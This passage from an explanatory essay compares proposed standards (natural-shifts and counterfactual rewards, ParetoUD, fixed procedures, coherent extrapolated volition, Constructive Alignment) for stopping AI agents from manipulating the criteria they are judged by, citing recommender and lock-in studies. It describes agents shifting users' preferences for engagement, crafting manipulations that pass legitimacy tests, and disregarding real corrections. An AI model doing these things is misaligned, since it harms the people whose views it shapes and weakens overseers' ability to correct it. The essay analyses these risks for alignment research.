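The test is better than accepting everything when *m* > *fk* / (*fk* + (1 − *u*)*h*), which is 2/23, or about 9%. It is better than rejecting everything when *m* < (1 − *f*)*k* / ((1 − *f*)*k* + *uh*), which is 8/17, or about 47%. Between these two values of *m*, the test is better than both rules. When *m* is 25%, the loss is 7.5 under either rule and half that under the test.

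There is such a range only if *f* + *u* is less than 1. Blocking changes at random would give error rates that add up to 1, so the test only has to be better than guessing. It may still not be worth using when manipulation is very rare. If one change in a thousand is manipulative, this test blocks about 200 legitimate changes and has a 70% chance of catching the manipulative one.

So far *m* and *u* have been fixed numbers, but an agent that knows the rule can alter both. Suppose that ten changes would happen anyway, and that one of them is somebody else's manipulation. The loss is 30 if all ten are accepted, 90 if all are rejected, and 27 on average if the test is used. Suppose also that the agent gains from any change it can get accepted, and can bring about three manipulations of its own. If the rule is to accept everything, it brings about all three, and the loss rises to 120. If the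 rule is to reject everything, it gains nothing by changing the criterion, and the loss stays at 90. If there is a test, the agent can look for manipulations that will pass, such as tokens that shopkeepers would keep using after they learned the truth. If it finds three, the average loss with the test rises to 117, and rejecting everything is the best of the three rules. If it finds only two, the average loss is 87, and the test is still slightly better than rejecting everything.

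## Standards between fixed and current

A test of legitimacy lets the standard change, but a capable agent can look for manipulations that pass it. A standard that lawful reform can change but the agent can't would be better. Researchers have suggested several candidates, mostly for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. We can apply them to the investor, who wants a total of 40 after the lawful reform and 100 after the manipulation.

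### What people would have thought without the agent

One idea is to judge the agent by the attitudes people would have had if it had never acted. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts reward. The outcome at each step is scored by the attitudes the person would have had by then without the agent. If several sets of attitudes were possible, the reward is an average weighted by how likely each one was.

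An agent gains nothing by changing people's minds about this standard, because its actions can't affect what would have happened without them. The standard can still change, which reduces lock-in. In the version of Bob's case where he already believes conspiracy theories at the start, he would recover after one step if left alone, so the believer evaluates only the first step and the original Bob evaluates the rest. Given the example's rewards, the system's best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once and then stop, whereas under initial reward it would have shown them to him forever.

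Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design, the counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that should hardly influence the user. The agent works out what standard the user would have given it if it had followed that policy, then pursues that standard in the real world. On the board of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have switched the reward to diamonds, so the agent gathers diamonds. Under suitable assumptions, the only reason such an agent could have to influence the actual standard is to learn more about the hypothetical one.

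If the safe policy had been to stand still, the agent would never have met the user, nobody would have corrected the mistake, and the agent would gather rocks. Doing nothing is therefore a poor baseline when people must interact with the agent to correct it.

Both designs give the investor the right totals without anyone having to decide whether either change was legitimate. Parliament would have replaced the currency anyway, so the total after the reform is 40. Nobody would have accepted the tokens without the agent's campaign, so the total after the manipulation is 100.

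But these standards exclude the agent's good influence along with the bad. Without her AI trainer, Diana would have stayed on the couch, so her natural attitude is not wanting to exercise, and the trainer leaves her there. If the investor's agent openly proposed a better currency and parliament adopted it after a long debate, the new notes would not count as money, because the reform would not have happened without the agent.

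They also allow manipulation by anyone else. If a ruler would have talked citizens out of regular elections whether or not the founders' council existed, the council has to accept the result. Derek, the would-be poet, would have kept his ambition if left alone, so under these standards his assistant still pushes him into a life he comes to hate.

Everitt and colleagues point out that their agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, the investor might see the agent make a reckless trade and tell it to value safe assets more. The agent can disregard this instruction because, in the hypothetical history, it never made that trade and so the investor never gave the instruction.

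### The recommender experiments of 2022

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agent, so it has to be estimated. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to do this for software that chooses what people see online.

The simulated users repeatedly picked an item from a list. Each user's preference was an angle, and most users began near 130°. Over time, users moved towards preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy. Users also chose less randomly when their preferences were in either of two ranges of angles, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences into those ranges.

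To approximate having no recommender, the researchers used one that showed items at random. Users who saw random items stayed fairly spread out, but they still drifted towards the region opposite the one where the ordinary recommenders pushed them. What counts as a "natural" shift therefore depends on what we put in the recommender's place.

The table compares three of the recommenders. The first optimised for immediate engagement, and the second learned to maximise engagement over the long run. The third also optimised over the long run, but its objective also included the value of the chosen items according to users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have had if shown random items.

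| Whose preferences evaluate the items | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run engagement plus the two other standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users who had seen random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but what it showed people had negative value by the preferences they started with. The third did far better by the two added standards and got about 30% less engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower. Because the third was trained to maximise the sum, its high sum is not independent evidence that it was good for users.

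The scores in the table rely on knowing the simulated users' true preferences. A real company would have to infer them, so the researchers also trained a model to do this from 7,500 histories of ten choices each, then used it to train new recommenders. The true sums were 15.52 with the added standards and 3.36 without them, and the model estimated them at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly and was nearly right about the safer recommender, but its estimate for the other was more than twice the true sum, which is a worrying overestimate in a safety check.

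The researchers had set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they did not claim that real users would behave the same way. Two years later, in the paper that introduced Bob and Derek, Carroll and colleagues listed natural shifts as one of eight flawed objectives. They also considered a stricter version, which forbids the system from altering the natural course of people's attitudes at all. In most of their examples, the system could comply only by taking no action.

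The method is harder to apply to money. A company can show random items to some of its users and see what happens, but a country can't easily keep a second economy for comparison.

### A veto for every attitude

Carroll and colleagues propose another rule that avoids having to say which attitudes are legitimate. A plan is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by every outlook that people could come to have. Writing EU_θ for the total expected reward as judged by someone with outlook θ, the condition is

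EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

If several plans pass, the agent must choose one that can't be made better by one outlook's standards without becoming worse by another's. The paper calls this objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows the agent to influence people, as long as none of the people they might become would object.

A single objection is enough to block a plan. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone, its total rises by 200 by the believing Bob's standards and falls by 110 by the original Bob's. The original Bob therefore vetoes every plan except leaving him alone. Most of us want that for Bob, but Diana's case has the same numbers, so the same veto stops her trainer from nudging her even once.

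The more outlooks people could come to hold, the more likely it is that an action would be objectionable under at least one of them, which is enough for the rule to forbid it. A very persuasive agent makes more outlooks reachable, including some that nobody would have had otherwise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit only inaction, and suggest that in such cases we might ask whether to build the system at all.

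One rule forbids the agent from doing anything that reduces its total by any criterion people could come to accept. For money, this rule is too strict in one way and too lax in another. After the lawful reform, the agent may earn new notes, since that doesn't reduce its total by any criterion. But it may not swap its 100 old notes for new ones, even while the bank still offers to, because it would lose all its money by the old criterion.

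Yet the agent may be free to spread its tokens. Suppose it earns 30 old notes by honest trade and spends 20 of them on advertising. It then has 110 by the old criterion, compared with 100 if it had done nothing, and 1,110 by the criterion that also counts tokens. The plan passes both criteria because it is compared with doing nothing, not with trading honestly. In Carroll and colleagues' model, someone who minds being deceived could object, because an outlook evaluates whatever happens to the person. A criterion for money measures only money, so it would not register the deception.

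### Fixing the procedure

A goal can also fix the rules by which the standard may change, so that whatever standard those rules produce is the one that applies. One version, counting the notes that the central bank has issued and not withdrawn, has already given the investor both of the right totals. This approach doesn't require estimating a history that never happened, and it includes reforms that nobody foresaw. It works only for institutions that have rules for changing their standards, so it doesn't help with informal status.

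Adding stages to the procedure makes it harder for the agent to win over the people who run it. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of getting any one body to approve its tokens, and a good reform has an 80% chance. If a change needs approval from three bodies that decide independently, the tokens get through 2.7% of the time and the reform about 51% of the time. Requiring all three approvals stops most of the manipulation, but it also blocks nearly half of the good reforms. The decisions may not be independent, though, since a campaign that wins over the public could sway all three bodies at once.

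If the agent tried to influence a decision, it is better to count what the procedure would have produced without the agent's involvement than to disregard the decision. If such decisions were disregarded, the agent could cancel any reform it disliked by lobbying for it. Counting the outcome without its involvement removes that incentive, as well as the incentive to lobby for changes it wants, but again requires estimating what would have happened.

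The procedure itself may turn out to be bad. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that anticipates how its current procedure will probably change the standard, but plans as if the procedure itself will stay the same. Such an agent has no reason to stop the user from replacing the procedure. If a counterfactual standard began to ignore real corrections, for example, the user could switch to a procedure that adopts the latest instruction. The agent would still have a reason to influence decisions made under the procedure. To remove that reason too, Everitt and colleagues combine this way of planning with a procedure whose results the agent can't expect to shift.

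### Starting again at set dates

A goal might instead use one standard for, say, five years and then switch to whichever standard is in force when that period ends. Reforms would still affect the goal, though late, and the investor would be stuck with obsolete notes for at most five years.

An agent that plans ahead can prepare for the date when its standard is updated, but it can also shape the update without planning to. Suppose an agent awards a town's prizes for five years from a fixed list of honourable occupations, and the town then surveys its residents to draw up a new list. If residents have taken the prizes as evidence of who deserves honour, their answers will partly repeat the old list, and the town will mistake this for their independent judgment.

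*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of loop between people and language models. In its mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person collects evidence and also consults an AI system, whose estimate is based on what everyone has told it. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence more than once.

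Let N − 1 be the number of people. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each person's reported belief, compared with taking it at face value, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. The loop needs two rounds to carry a belief from the system to the people and back again, and in that time it multiplies the confidence attached to the belief by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new evidence matters less and less and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

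Tomašev and colleagues' model gave more hopeful results for assistants that keep updating, but it holds the influence of experience on people constant. Resetting a goal is therefore more likely to work if people keep learning from a source other than the agent and give that source as much weight as before.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for the young. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. On all four, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far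 to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

The evidence about real people comes from about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. If there is a loop, users' ideas should become less varied when a new version trained on more recent human writing arrives. On the main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes that could be examined.

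The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the year, the variety of such ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain what caused the drops. A loss of variety is also a much weaker effect than lock-in. The study gives good reason to expect that updates *can* be captured, but only early evidence that this is happening.

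One precaution is to take the new standard from people who have had little to do with the agent. That might work for a town's prizes if the next town is similar, but it won't work for a currency that everyone uses.

### What people would want after reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard that doesn't depend on what people think at any particular date. He begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

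Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to all of humanity. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that largely agreed. If the result was too chaotic, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that could change as people's morals improved. He pointed out that Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory, and thought that something ordinary today might horrify later generations in the same way. A list of moral principles written by programmers would preserve the programmers' mistakes, while extrapolating how people's values would develop might reveal those mistakes before anyone living had noticed them.

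The proposal also partly protects against manipulation. Shopkeepers fooled by planted news stories would know about the trick if they knew more. The investor would presumably still want money that buys things, so the totals would be 40 after the reform and 100 after the manipulation. In this respect, the standard resembles Lewis's appeal to ideal conditions.

But somebody has to decide what counts as ideal reflection. Suppose one planner has the townspeople reflect by spending a year in the hospital, while another has them spend it in a monastery. They might come to honour nurses after the year in the hospital, or hermits after the year in the monastery. Either way, they would know more than they did before. We can't settle which kind of reflection is better by asking the townspeople's wiser selves, because we would first have to decide how to make them wiser.

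Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose where the process starts, but he argues that they don't have to get it exactly right. The first version only has to be good enough to find out what people would want in its place, and it can then rewrite or replace itself. This would settle the matter if every reasonable starting point led to the same result, but he allows that different ones might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He is content with any of them as long as the world ends up a good place to live, which will not reassure people who disagree about which lives are good.

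He also ran into the problem of fixed procedures while writing the essay. He had set out rules for how much agreement the system would need before it acted, then decided they should not be built in from the start, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove if people have to compromise about removing it.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would have been horrified by some of its improvements, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with today's attitudes could block moral progress for the same reason that a goal with fixed standards would not reflect it.

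Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward" because it treats one standard as correct throughout. They see nothing wrong with this if the standard does lead to good behaviour, but think choosing it requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from their mathematics. Even the right standard could lead an agent to change people so that they no longer shared it, as happened to Derek.

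### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* doesn't try to find the one set of attitudes that should count. In its proposal, an AI system pursues an estimate of people's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them:

- It must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person must not strongly regret what happened when they look back at the end.
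- The person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not grow, on average.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Judging in hindsight gives little protection against manipulation, because Bob will approve of his conversion once he is a believer. The limit on factual error is more useful. It would count against the council whose reports are all true but cover only elections that led to riots, because those reports make citizens' beliefs about elections in general less accurate. The limit may not rule out the tokens, because if the agent predicts that every shop will soon accept them and shopkeepers respond by accepting them, the prediction comes true.

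The limit based on a baseline needs more work. It compares the average preferences that the system's policy would produce with those that the baseline would produce. If preferences are positions on a scale, a system could toss a coin and push someone hard to the left or hard to the right without changing the average. The paper also adds up the difference at every step and caps the total, so a lasting change of one unit would reach a cap of ten in ten steps, even if it came from an excellent lesson.

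The choice of baseline can prevent this. The paper suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, so that ordinary teaching doesn't use up any of the allowance. But whoever chooses the baseline largely decides which influence is acceptable. In a town that despises nurses, for example, staying close to a baseline of no intervention would preserve that attitude. The paper acknowledges that such a baseline is not enough where existing attitudes already involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

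The paper criticises ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. The limits it proposes are more flexible, partly because it doesn't specify their sizes, how to measure preferences or which baseline to use. It includes no experiments and describes its proposal as a starting point. For now, it is more useful as a list of design decisions than as a standard to apply to the investor's agent.

### The two cases under each standard

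The investor wants 40 in the first case and 100 in the second.

| Standard | Lawful reform | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | 100 | 100 |
| Current reading | 40 | 1,100 |
| What people would have accepted without the agent | 40, or 100 if the reform would not have happened without the agent | 100 |
| A veto for every reachable criterion | No single total. The agent may earn new notes but may not swap old notes for them. | No single total. The agent may spread its tokens if honest trade covers the cost. |
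| Fixed procedure | 40 | 100, or 1,100 if the agent wins over the people who decide |
| New standard at set dates | 100 until the next date, then 40 | 100 until the next date, then 1,100 if people still accept the tokens |
| What the investor would want after reflection | Probably 40 | Probably 100, but this depends on how we imagine the reflection |
| *Constructive Alignment* | Probably 40, if the estimate of the investor's well-being depends on what the money can buy | No clear answer until someone sets the limits and the baseline |
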